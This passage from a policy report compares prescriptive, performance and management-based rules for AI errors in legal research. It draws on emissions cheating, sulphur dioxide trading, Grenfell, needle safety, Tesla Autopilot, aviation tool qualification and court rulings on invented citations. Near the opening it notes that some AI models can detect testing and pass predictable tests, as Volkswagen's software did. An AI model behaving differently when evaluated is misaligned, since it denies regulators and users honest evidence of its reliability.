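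The cars already had emissions controls, and the software turned them down, so specifying the equipment would not have solved the problem. It would have helped to measure cars in ordinary use, at times and in conditions that the manufacturer could not predict. The Clean Air Act's ban on "defeat devices", a prescriptive rule, did provide useful support by letting the EPA act against the software itself. Suppliers of AI tools could pass a predictable test in the same way, perhaps without intending to, since some AI models can detect when someone is testing them.

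### Scrubbers and sulphur dioxide trading

Prescriptive rules also fail, though often less visibly, because the harm is missed improvements or money spent for little benefit. American policy on sulphur dioxide allows an unusually direct comparison of prescriptive and outcome rules.

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. A power plant can reduce its emissions by burning low-sulphur coal or by installing a scrubber, which absorbs the gas from the exhaust. In 1977 Congress required new coal plants to remove a percentage of the sulphur dioxide they would otherwise emit. The EPA set that percentage at 70 to 90, depending on the coal. Even a plant that burned low-sulphur coal had to remove 70%, so in practice every new coal plant needed a scrubber.

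This was nominally a performance standard, because it specified a percentage and did not mention a machine. But Bennear and Coglianese note in The Regulatory Review that the White House budget office, which reviews federal regulations, considers that label misleading when there is only one feasible way to comply. A rule for legal AI could have the same defect. If a tool could meet the maximum error rate only by using one company's database, the rule would in effect require everyone to buy that database.

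The scrubber requirement was expensive for plants that could have used cleaner coal instead. It also applied only to new plants, which gave companies a reason to keep older and dirtier ones running. Plants that already removed the required share of sulphur dioxide gained nothing by removing more. In *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2003), David Popp examined scrubber patents and found that before 1990, new inventions made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur dioxide.

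In 1990 Congress instead capped power plants' total sulfur dioxide emissions and issued tradable allowances, each permitting one ton. The scheme began in 1995 with the dirtiest plants and extended to most others in 2000. A company could install a scrubber, change its coal or buy allowances from someone who had cut emissions more cheaply. Monitors in the chimneys recorded what each plant emitted. Power plants' emissions fell by about a third between 1990 and 2005. Popp found that inventions after 1990 increased the share of sulfur dioxide that scrubbers removed.

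*Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities* (Carlson, Burtraw, Cropper and Palmer, 2000) estimated that trading could save $700 million to $800 million a year in the long run compared with a uniform limit on emission rates, and about twice as much compared with compulsory scrubbers. It also found that companies missed most of the possible gains from trading in the first two years. Costs fell mostly because companies were free to use low-sulphur coal as it became cheaper and as plants got better at burning it.

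This is good evidence for performance standards, but the conditions suited them very well. Instruments could measure the gas continuously, and the scheme could treat a ton from one plant as equivalent to a ton from another. Regulators should not copy the trading part for AI errors, because a supplier that prevented an invented citation in a parking dispute would not make up for one in a murder appeal.

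### Grenfell Tower and the guidance on fire safety

Nobody can observe how well a tall building's fire safety works until the building burns. Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, caught fire on 14 June 2017. The fire spread through cladding added in a recent refurbishment and engulfed almost the whole building within a few hours. It killed 72 people, 18 of them children, according to the UK government.

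English law set an outcome for external walls, which had to "adequately resist the spread of fire", with regard to the building's height and use. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* explains that ministers could also approve documents that gave practical guidance on the requirements. The Inquiry notes that the guidance on fire, Approved Document B, was not mandatory and described only one or more ways of meeting the law.

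The Grenfell Tower inquiry's first report, in 2019, concluded that the building's walls had breached the legal requirement. The inquiry could apply the requirement's broad wording after the fire, but that wording had not stopped anyone from installing the cladding. Many designers and contractors treated the guidance as the law. Part of that guidance relied on a rating called Class 0, which concerned how fire behaved at the surface of a panel and was a poor predictor of how the plastic core of Grenfell's panels would behave.

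Coglianese and colleagues had described this danger years earlier. Small firms often lack the resources to work out how to meet a performance standard, so governments and trade bodies publish codes of practice. The codes can then turn into the prescriptive rules that the standard was supposed to replace. In the English case, the industry neither did the careful thinking that a broad standard requires nor had a detailed rule that reliably kept dangerous panels off tall buildings.

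Designers also depended on manufacturers' tests, some of which were misleading. Celotex, which made most of the tower's insulation, passed a large fire test using a wall with extra fire-resistant boards, then marketed the insulation without disclosing them. Like Volkswagen's regulators, its customers had results from a test that did not match what was sold.

The UK government's *Progress report May 2026* (2026) sets out the inquiry's recommendations. The inquiry said each section of the revised guidance should warn readers that following it does not guarantee that they comply with the law. It declined to propose an acceptable rate of fire spread for the guidance, because every building is different, and wanted a qualified fire engineer to make the calculation. It also said manufacturers should give the regulator the full testing history of any product the regulator certifies. For the riskiest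 buildings, it recommended that a senior manager at the firm leading the design state that the firm has taken all reasonable steps to make the building safe. The government expects to publish its recommendations for updating Approved Document B in 2027, ten years after the fire.

In the meantime, England has added a prescriptive rule, which since late 2018 has banned combustible materials from the external walls of new high-rise blocks of flats. A ban is inflexible, but it makes sense here. Some participants in the workshop that Coglianese and colleagues describe thought prescriptive rules might be preferable where the risk is high and existing technology works well, and builders already know how to make walls that don't burn.

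### When to require a plan instead

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) suggests that the choice of rule should depend on how easily the government can measure results and how similar the regulated firms are. A prescriptive rule suits firms that work in similar ways and change slowly, because a regulator can find one good method for all of them. When firms differ and results are hard to measure, the best remaining option may be to require each firm to analyse its own risks.

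| | Firms are alike and change slowly | Firms differ or change quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Results are cheap to measure** | Performance standard or prescriptive rule | Performance standard |
| **Results are costly to measure** | Prescriptive rule | Management-based rule |

Meat processing belongs in the bottom right corner. For most of the twentieth century, US inspectors examined carcasses by sight and smell, which cannot detect bacteria, so a plant could pass inspection and still ship contaminated meat. Some meat also has to leave the plant before laboratory test results arrive. From the late 1990s, regulators therefore required each plant to identify where contamination could occur, set limits at those points, monitor them and keep records.

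Salmonella in sampled meat fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product. But when officials reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, they found significant violations in 44, and 42 of those had incomplete analyses of their own hazards. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they might need another five years to review every plan in their areas. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that comparing the years before and after the rule does not rule out other causes. One likely cause is the Salmonella performance standards introduced by the same reform, so the testing may have contributed as much to the improvement as the plans did.

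Evidence from toxic chemicals is more persuasive because some states adopted management-based rules and others did not. Massachusetts required companies that used large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but did not require them to carry out their plans. The state reported that toxic chemical use fell by 41% between 1990 and 1999 and credited the programme with part of the fall. The fall alone is weak evidence that the programme worked, because many other New England states without a comparable programme also cut toxic emissions faster than the national average.

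Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, using the fact that 14 states adopted management-based regulations in the 1990s. Plants under these rules reduced their total toxic releases more than other plants did and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also finds that pollution prevention programmes can affect releases. It also gives a reason for caution about the data, because what companies report may vary with regulators' ability to verify it.

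Coglianese and Lazer argue that requiring a company to write a plan can change what it does, even if it is free to ignore the plan. Companies sometimes don't look for improvements that would benefit both themselves and the public, because they expect the search to cost more than it returns. Once the law forces them to search, they may adopt what they find. But if an improvement would cost the company money, the regulator has to check both that the plan is honest and that the company follows it. Private auditors can do some of this checking, but they have a reason to be lenient with the clients who pay them.

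### Applying the lessons to AI

One rule is unlikely to suit every kind of AI error. Invented citations are easy to detect, so "every citation must exist" is a sensible performance standard. A management-based rule looks more suitable for omitted decisions, because they are harder to detect and law firms use AI for different things. Such a rule would require each firm to identify the work in which an omission would be serious and decide who repeats the research.

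The case for requiring only a plan is stronger for law firms than for suppliers. A firm that cites invented cases in a filing risks a fine and embarrassment, so it has its own reasons to follow a sensible plan. A supplier has much less reason to do so if it is not liable and its buyers cannot see how accurate its tool is. It might write an impressive plan but carry out only the cheap parts.

Prescriptive rules will probably become outdated faster for AI than they did for power stations, because a scrubber lasts for decades while AI suppliers may replace a model within months. A rule that required one technique for reducing hallucinations could easily keep that technique in use after a better one had appeared. Narrow bans are easier to defend where the hazard is serious and everyone already has a safe alternative, as with combustible cladding.

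People under a broad duty to verify are also likely to follow the accompanying guidance more closely than the duty itself. If a bar association published a five-step checklist for legal research with AI, many lawyers would complete it and stop. The guidance therefore needs to be reliable enough for common tasks, and whoever issues it needs to update it when errors get past it. A warning that the checklist does not guarantee compliance is honest, but lawyers still need to know what else to do.

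Tests of AI tools need the safeguards that the emissions test lacked. A regulator could take samples from real use, keep some test questions secret and require the supplier to disclose the tests its product failed. The regulator would also have to decide when a changed product needs a new test. New Zealand's houses failed because of a combination of changes that each seemed acceptable. A legal research product can also change piece by piece, as its supplier replaces the model, the database or the instructions that connect them.

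Some features of these cases do not transfer well to AI. Sulphur dioxide is the same substance in every chimney, but an AI tool's accuracy depends on what people ask it. Problems should also show up sooner in court filings than they did in buildings, because opposing counsel may discover an invented precedent within days, while a leaking wall can rot for years before anyone notices. Problems with private advice may not show up as quickly, because a tenant who moves out on a chatbot's bad advice may never learn that it was wrong.

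The rules in these cases mostly bound companies that make or build things, so they are much better evidence about how to specify an obligation than about whether to place it on suppliers or users. Grenfell comes closest to the choice between the two, because the designers and contractors were users of products that other companies had made and tested. The inquiry wanted both disclosure of test results by manufacturers and responsibility for the finished building from designers. But those designers were professionals, whereas New Zealand's homeowners had to choose their own certifiers under a law that gave them no specific protection against defects, and most could not judge whether a wall would keep out the rain. A closer comparison between user duties and tool controls has to come from fields that have used both against the same harm, such as road safety, where the law regulates both how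 drivers behave and what manufacturers put in the car.

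## Choosing between careful users and safer equipment: workplaces, roads and aviation

Workplace safety rules cover both people and equipment. Specialists rank the two using a standard framework, the *hierarchy of controls*, which orders ways of dealing with a hazard from most to least reliable. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health promotes a version with five levels.

| Level | Needle injuries in a hospital | Invented citations in a law firm |
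|---|---|---|
| **Elimination** | Give the drug as a tablet | Do the research without AI |
| **Substitution** | Use a needle-free connector on a drip | Use a tool that can cite only decisions in a legal database |
| **Engineering control** | Use a needle that covers itself after use | Use software that blocks filing until every citation matches a database record |
| **Administrative control** | Train staff not to put caps back on used needles | Require a lawyer to look up every citation |
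| **Protective equipment** | Wear gloves | No close equivalent |

The higher levels of the hierarchy of controls still work when someone is tired or in a hurry, while the lower ones need everybody to do the right thing every time. An output duty is an administrative control, so it ranks near the bottom. Not every tool control ranks near the top, however. A licence that doesn't change the tool prevents no errors, and a law firm can't use an engineering control against omitted decisions unless somebody sells one that works.

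### Safer needles in American hospitals

A needle used on a patient can transmit HIV or hepatitis if it then pricks a nurse. A federal standard had required safer practices since 1991. The Needlestick Safety and Prevention Act, which became law in November 2000, also required employers to provide devices with built-in protection, involve frontline staff in choosing them, review safety plans every year and keep a detailed log of injuries.

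*Percutaneous Injuries before and after the Needlestick Safety and Prevention Act* (Phillips, Conaway and Jagger, 2012) analysed 23,908 injuries at 85 hospitals in ten states between 1995 and 2005. Injuries per 100 full-time staff had been rising gradually before the law. In 2001, when the law took effect, the rate dropped by about 38% (95% confidence interval 35 to 41), and it stayed well below the old level through 2005.

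The timing is good evidence that the law mattered, but the study had no comparison group of hospitals outside the law, and the hospitals volunteered their data. The law also changed several things at once. Phillips and colleagues note that hospitals switched rapidly to safer devices while inspectors cited more employers for violations, so the study cannot separate the effect of the needles from that of enforcement. Better record-keeping is unlikely to explain the drop, because a new duty to log injuries would probably have raised the recorded number.

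Operating rooms are a rough comparison group, because the requirement for safer devices received little attention there. Using data from 87 hospitals, Jagger, Berguer and colleagues reported in *Increase in Sharps Injuries in Surgical Settings versus Nonsurgical Settings* that injuries in surgery increased relative to other settings after the law passed. This supports the view that the safer devices reduced injuries elsewhere, although surgeons also use scalpels and stitching needles, which are harder to shield.

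Later research is less clear. *Circumstances of Percutaneous Sharps Injuries in German Healthcare Workers* describes the wider evidence as conflicting, with moderate-quality support for safer devices in drawing blood and giving intravenous injections. At an Italian hospital that gradually adopted safety devices that work without any action by the user, *Time Trends of Percutaneous Injuries in Hospital Nurses* found that injuries among day-shift nurses fell by about 21% a year from 2007 to 2016. Injuries among night-shift nurses fell until 2012 and then rose by 13.5% a year, while the night shift became younger and less experienced. The study could not establish the cause, but the rise is a reason to maintain training even when equipment improves.

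The American law on needles required hospitals, which are users, to provide safer equipment. It placed no duty on manufacturers, but it gave them a large market for safer products. A court or bar association could likewise require law firms to use AI research tools that check citations automatically, without needing any power over the companies that build them.

### Drivers who have to supervise

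Partly automated driving is closer to AI research tools than a needle is, because the machine does the work and a person has to catch its mistakes. Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead. It is a "Level 2" system on the scale of the engineering body SAE International, so the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Drivers therefore have a duty very like an output duty. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes the driver as the operator of the vehicle, responsible for its movement even when the car is steering.

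The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021 after eleven incidents involving Teslas and stationary emergency vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency reviewed 956 reported crashes and set aside 489, for reasons such as poor data, another driver being at fault or Autopilot being off. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part.

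NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes for which investigators could work this out. In 82% of the 135 crashes where they could tell how the driver had reacted, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. Yet these drivers had passed the checks Tesla used to make sure they were paying attention.

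NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined weak checks on drivers with a system that let them do very little, and called the company an industry outlier. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off. Competing systems paused while the driver steered and then resumed, which made it easier for the driver to stay involved. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged people to trust the system too much.

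These figures show how supervision fails, but they do not measure how often, because crash reports leave out drivers who caught a mistake in time. NHTSA also could not establish the crash rate with Autopilot on. Tesla mostly received data from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of crashes reported to the police set off airbags.

The crashes are still evidence against relying on penalties alone. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, a user who has enough to lose will check. These drivers were risking their own lives and still did not watch the road, so a larger fine would probably have made little difference. The lawyer reading her thirtieth citation has a related problem with attention, although she can take breaks and does not have to react within five seconds.

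### What the recall changed

In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 of its US cars with Autopilot. The recall was an over-the-air software update. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but accepted that its controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". The update made some warnings larger and checked drivers more strictly in two situations: just after they turned Autopilot on, and near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway. It also suspended Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly failed to pay attention. The driver remained responsible throughout, and the update was a control on the tool meant to make drivers carry out their duty as users.

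NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and on the same day opened another, described in NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), into whether the update was adequate. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its concerns:

- Cars that already had the update had been in 20 crashes of the kinds that led to the recall.
- With the camera that watches the driver covered, testers could find no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.
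- One fix made it more obvious to drivers that they had accidentally turned off the steering. It was off by default in cars already on the road, and a driver could turn it on or off while moving.

Twenty crashes do not prove that the update failed, because the figure does not account for the crashes it prevented or how far people drove. The test with the covered camera is more worrying, since it suggests that the stricter checks depended on a part that drivers could easily block.

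The recall did reach nearly every car. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of the total, had the update by the end of 2025. A training course would probably not reach that share of drivers. But a tool control that works through the user's attention has the same limit as the duty it supports, since both depend on the user concentrating. Missy Cummings, who studies how people use automated driving, told Fortune (2024) that you can keep your eyes on the road and still be "a million miles away in your head".

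### How a jury divided the fault

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and looked for it on the floor. The car ran a stop sign at more than 60 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend.

Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that a jury in August 2025 found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the kinds of road it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive. Tesla has to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant.

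Tesla had done much better when drivers or their families sued, winning two earlier California trials over Autopilot (Insurance Journal, 2025). In one of the earlier cases, the driver had been drinking (Marquette Law School, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*). In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing from Tesla. Benavides Leon was a bystander, so McGee's carelessness did not count against her claim. Like a client whose lawyer files an AI-drafted brief, she did not choose the tool and had no way to check it.

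The verdict could still be overturned. The trial judge upheld it in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026), and the case is now before a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, has urged that court not to create a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. NHTSA's finding that Tesla was the outlier weakens this argument as it applies to driver monitoring, although NHTSA made its comparison several years after the crash. According to the news site Electrek, a Florida bill that would have limited manufacturers' liability died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again.

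### Where driving stands in late 2026

Attention has moved to Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving, which handles city streets but still requires supervision. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) examines nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect that glare or something in the air was blinding its cameras, or it warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA moved the case to a more advanced stage in March 2026 and demanded more data in July in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). A separate NHTSA investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns traffic violations with Full Self-Driving on, which seem to happen most often at intersections.

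The driver can still be the main cause of a crash. In July 2026, federal investigators confirmed that a driver had overridden the system in another fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). Outsiders often cannot tell whether the driver was the main cause. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal records so heavily redacted that it is unclear what the public can learn from them. The case for holding suppliers liable is stronger when buyers can find out less.

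Tesla has also begun to remove the supervising driver. On 3 September 2026 it started commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), into how Tesla had certified that the cars meet federal safety standards. A passenger in a Cybercab cannot correct its driving, so a duty to supervise would be pointless and the rules have to apply to the car or the company running it. The same is true of any AI tool that acts before a person can see what it is about to do.

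### Aviation's rule: check the output or qualify the tool

Section 12.2 of DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011, sets a precise rule for when companies that write aircraft software may trust the software tools they use. The Federal Aviation Administration accepts DO-178C as one way, though not the only way, to show that an aircraft's software is safe enough to approve.

Under section 12.2, a tool needs qualification if it meets both of these conditions:

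1. It eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires.
2. Nobody verifies its output in the way that section 6 of the standard prescribes, through reviews, analyses and tests.

The evidence for qualifying a tool must give at least as much confidence as the process the tool replaced. A company can therefore qualify the tool or check everything it produces. Either way, the company seeking approval for the aircraft has to show that somebody dealt with the tool's errors.

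The amount of evidence needed to qualify a tool under DO-178C depends on how much harm the aircraft's software could do and how the tool could contribute to that harm. The standard sets five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the most demanding.

| If the aircraft software failed, the result could be | Tool could put an error into the aircraft software | Tool could miss an error, and the company also relies on it to cut back some other process | Tool could only miss an error |
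|---|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophic** (Level A) | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| **Hazardous** (Level B) | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| **Major** (Level C) | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| **Minor** (Level D) | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A companion standard, DO-330, sets out what each level requires. At TQL-5, the company using the tool writes down what it needs the tool to do and shows that the tool does it in the company's own working environment. The company does not need to know how the supplier built it. At TQL-1, the supplier has to develop the tool about as rigorously as the most critical aircraft software, with evidence covering its requirements, design, code and tests.

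Qualification covers a particular use, like approval of a medical device for a stated purpose. A company that wants to use the tool in another project, or to install a new version, has to show that the old evidence still applies. This would be awkward for a chatbot whose supplier updates the model every few months. The 1992 edition of the standard, DO-178B, also restricted qualification to tools that always give the same output for the same input, and many AI products don't do this. A large language model probably could not qualify at TQL-1, because nobody can trace its billions of weights back to written requirements. TQL-5 is more realistic, since a company could keep to one version and test it thoroughly on one narrow task.

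### The car industry's version

Carmakers use ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Part 8 includes a method for deciding how much confidence a software tool needs, based on two judgements.

The first is *tool impact*. A tool is in class TI1 if there is a good argument that its malfunction could neither introduce a safety-related error nor cause somebody to miss one, and in TI2 otherwise. The second is *tool error detection*, the chance that something else in the development process will prevent or catch the tool's mistake. It is high in class TD1, medium in TD2 and low or unknown in TD3. Together they give a tool confidence level (TCL):

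| | TD1: high chance of catching the error | TD2: medium | TD3: low or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1: no possible effect on safety** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2: possible effect on safety** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At the other two levels, a company can qualify a tool using its record in earlier use, an assessment of the supplier's development process, direct tests, or evidence that the supplier followed a safety standard. For the most dangerous vehicle functions, ISO 26262 recommends the last two over the others. A company that is unsure which class applies must choose the more cautious one.

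The aviation rule depends on whether the company carried out specified checks. The car rule depends more on the company's estimate of how well its checks work. This estimate is close to m in De Chiara and colleagues' model, the chance that a check exposes a hallucination. A company can therefore account for weak checks, but if it overrates its reviewers, it can put a tool in TD1 and avoid qualifying it. Automation bias makes that mistake likely when the only check is one person reading fluent AI text.

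### Applying the method to two AI tools

Suppose an aerospace company uses one AI tool to write flight-control code and another to summarise 400 test reports, and a carmaker does the same for its braking software. Engineers at both companies review and test every line of the generated code as they would a colleague's. They read only the summary of the test reports, although DO-178C, the aviation software standard, requires somebody at the aerospace company to review the results.

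| | Code generator | Summariser |
|---|---|---|
| **Possible error** | Wrong instruction in the flight or braking software | Failed test missing from the summary |
| **Who would catch it** | Engineers, through full review and testing | Nobody |
| **DO-178C** | No qualification | TQL-5, or TQL-4 in Level A or B software if the company also uses the summary to cut back some other process |
| **ISO 26262** | TI2 and TD1, so TCL1: no qualification | TI2 and TD3, so TCL3: qualification |

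Only the summariser needs qualification, even though the code generator is more dangerous if it fails unnoticed, because the need for qualification depends entirely on what the engineers do with the output. If they read all 400 reports and used the summary only to decide where to start, the summariser would not need qualification. A tool that summarised staff meetings would not need it either, even if nobody checked its output, because it would not replace any step that the safety standard requires.

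"Fully tested" also has to be understood in the sense used in section 6. The company must run the code to see whether it works, review it against its requirements, and show that the tests exercised all of it. If the company also used an AI tool to write the tests and nobody reviewed them, the test-writing tool would need qualification even though the code generator did not.

Lawyers could apply the same method to each type of error separately. A research tool needs no qualification for invented cases if the lawyer looks up every citation in her draft. If she relies on it to find every relevant decision and never repeats the search, it does need qualification for omissions, and Williams argues that the evidence needed to qualify it does not exist. A bar association could adopt the aviation rule in a sentence or two by requiring a lawyer either to verify the output herself or to have evidence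 that the tool is reliable enough for that task. It is less certain that lawyers would follow the rule, because nobody inspects a law firm's research before it files a brief, whereas aviation authorities examine a company's plans before they approve an aircraft.

### The engineer's seal

Engineers who design bridges and buildings work under a much simpler rule. American states license professional engineers, and many plans need a licensed engineer's seal and signature before construction can begin. The engineer must have been in "responsible charge", which means personally directing and controlling the work. States do not license structural analysis programs, and the engineer is responsible for the design whether she did the calculations by hand or used such a program.

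Engineering bodies have applied the same principle to AI. The American Society of Civil Engineers' policy is that AI cannot be held accountable and cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgement. In Case 24-02, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers considered a hypothetical engineer who used AI to draft a report and a set of plans, and who reviewed the plans only briefly before sealing them. The board found that the engineer had acted unethically by sealing plans without being properly in charge of them. It did not object to AI drafting as such, and it saw no general duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it.

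The seal is almost purely an output duty, and it suits people who can tell when an answer looks wrong. A structural engineer can estimate the load on a beam by hand and notice if the software is out by a factor of ten. She is less likely to notice a safety feature missing from sheet 83 of a set of plans, because the omission doesn't produce an implausible number. If her firm gives her one morning to review a hundred AI-drafted sheets, she cannot be in responsible charge of them in any useful sense, even if she is willing to sign them.

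## Writing a duty to verify: what courts have tried

Like an engineer's seal, a lawyer's signature on a court filing makes the signer responsible for the content, whatever tools she used. In applying this principle to AI since 2023, some American courts have kept their existing rules, some have added a sentence to them or required a certificate, and a few have banned the tool. Their wording is useful to anyone drafting an output duty in another field, since many of the problems have little to do with law.

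### From invented cases to invented quotations

*Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, was the first of these cases to attract wide attention. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such decisions, records that lawyers in an injury claim against the airline used ChatGPT because their legal research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline questioned them, they stood by the cases and produced copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

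Anyone with a legal database could have exposed those citations in minutes. More recent errors take longer to find. Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, lists 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in one reply brief. Almost all of the quotations came with a citation to a real decision. The brief also claimed that an earlier court had reversed a penalty when the court had upheld it.

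The lawyer in *Fletcher* first said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The court searched the case summaries on the free websites she named and found none of the quotations. Her other two sources, Casetext (now part of CoCounsel) and vLex, are AI products, but the court did not establish which tool caused the errors. It fined her $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been frank.

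In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), the tool is known to be CoCounsel, which belongs to the legal database Westlaw. A member of a Kentucky lawyer's staff uploaded court documents to it to produce a first draft of an appeal brief. The lawyer worked on the draft for six hours and filed it under the name "CoCounsel Skill Results". The brief contained three invented quotations attributed to real authorities and misdescribed two decisions. The court removed him from the case, refused to pay him and sent its opinion to those responsible for lawyer discipline. His client, who was appealing his prison sentence, had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs.

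The Sixth Circuit added that lawyers must check AI output even when a trusted legal company supplies the tool, and that leaving the check to unnamed staff was not enough. The six hours also matter for how a rule is worded, because a requirement that a human review the draft would arguably have been met even though the quotations were false.

### Relying on the general duty

The simplest option is to rely on existing rules. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a paper in a federal trial court certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, she believes its legal arguments are warranted by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. The rule doesn't mention AI, but it covers papers drafted with AI tools.

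The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' general professional duties to AI. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, quotes the opinion's advice that the level of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". The opinion also lets lawyers verify less when earlier testing supports it. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't quantify how much checking is enough.

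The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed going further by requiring everyone who filed a document to certify either that no generative AI was used to prepare it or that a human had checked the AI's text for accuracy. Thirteen judges, professors and practitioners commented, and many of them said that existing rules already required accuracy. The court dropped the proposal in 2024 and posted a reminder on its website instead.

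Two years later, in *Fletcher*, Elrod still considered the existing rules adequate but wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better". Both can be true, since a court may have enough power to punish errors and still prevent few of them.

A general duty adds no work for careful lawyers, and nobody has to define AI. But Rule 11 fits the problem of invented cases less closely than it seems to, because it requires the legal argument to be warranted, and an invented case can support an argument that happens to be right. In an Arizona case that Charlotin records, a magistrate judge found that a lawyer had broken Rule 11 by failing to verify citations. The court later reversed all the sanctions, then reinstated two of them on other grounds. A general duty also does little to help people who have never heard of Rule 11 and don't know that chatbots invent cases. The Southern District of Texas'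 *In re: Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings* (2025) restates Rule 11 and adds a caution about AI to help them.

### Restating the duty for every source

Florida made the duty more specific without tying it to AI. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) amended Rule 2.515 so that everyone who signs a court filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The amended rule has applied since 15 June 2026 to lawyers and to people representing themselves. Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

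The signer in Florida makes the same promise whether the error came from a chatbot, a colleague or her own memory, so nobody has to prove that she used AI, and the rule will not need updating when the tools change. Another part of the rule covers only what she knows and believes, but the new promise has no such qualification. Under a literal reading, she breaks it if a case she cites does not exist, even if she honestly believed it did. Courts "may" impose penalties but do not have to, so they can still be lenient about an honest mistake.

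"Accurately cited" is less clear. It should cover an invented quotation, but a lawyer could argue that a citation is accurate if the name, volume and page are right, even if the decision held the opposite of what she claims. A drafter could add that each authority must support the point for which the filing cites it. That would protect courts better, but lawyers disagree in good faith about what decisions support, and the losing side could be accused of misconduct. A narrower rule would forbid signers to misstate what a court decided.

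The court also barred Florida's local courts from imposing their own disclosure or certification requirements for AI. Several had already done so, and the court thought their requirements reasonable but worried about the "patchwork" they created. Local courts can still warn people about AI, which partly makes up for the lack of any mention of AI in the rule.

### Requiring people to verify AI output

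The Eastern District of Texas has tried several of these options. In December 2023 it adopted rules telling lawyers and people representing themselves to verify computer-generated content, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal District Court (E.D. Tex.) Adding New Rules About AI Use*. Two years later, the court's *General Order Amending Local Rules* (2025) reported that a growing number of filings contained unchecked AI material despite the warning. Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* (2025) explains that the court extended its main civil rule, which had covered only people without lawyers, to all litigants.

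Judge Marcia Crone of the Eastern District of Texas then went further in July 2026. Her order, *Disclosure and Certification Requirements for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), requires anyone who drafts a pleading with AI to disclose it and to certify that they have independently verified the AI's work and that using AI did not expose confidential information.

It is unclear whether the 2023 rules failed, because AI use was spreading at the same time and nobody knows how many bad filings there would have been without the rules. A fair test would compare the district with a similar one that issued no warning.

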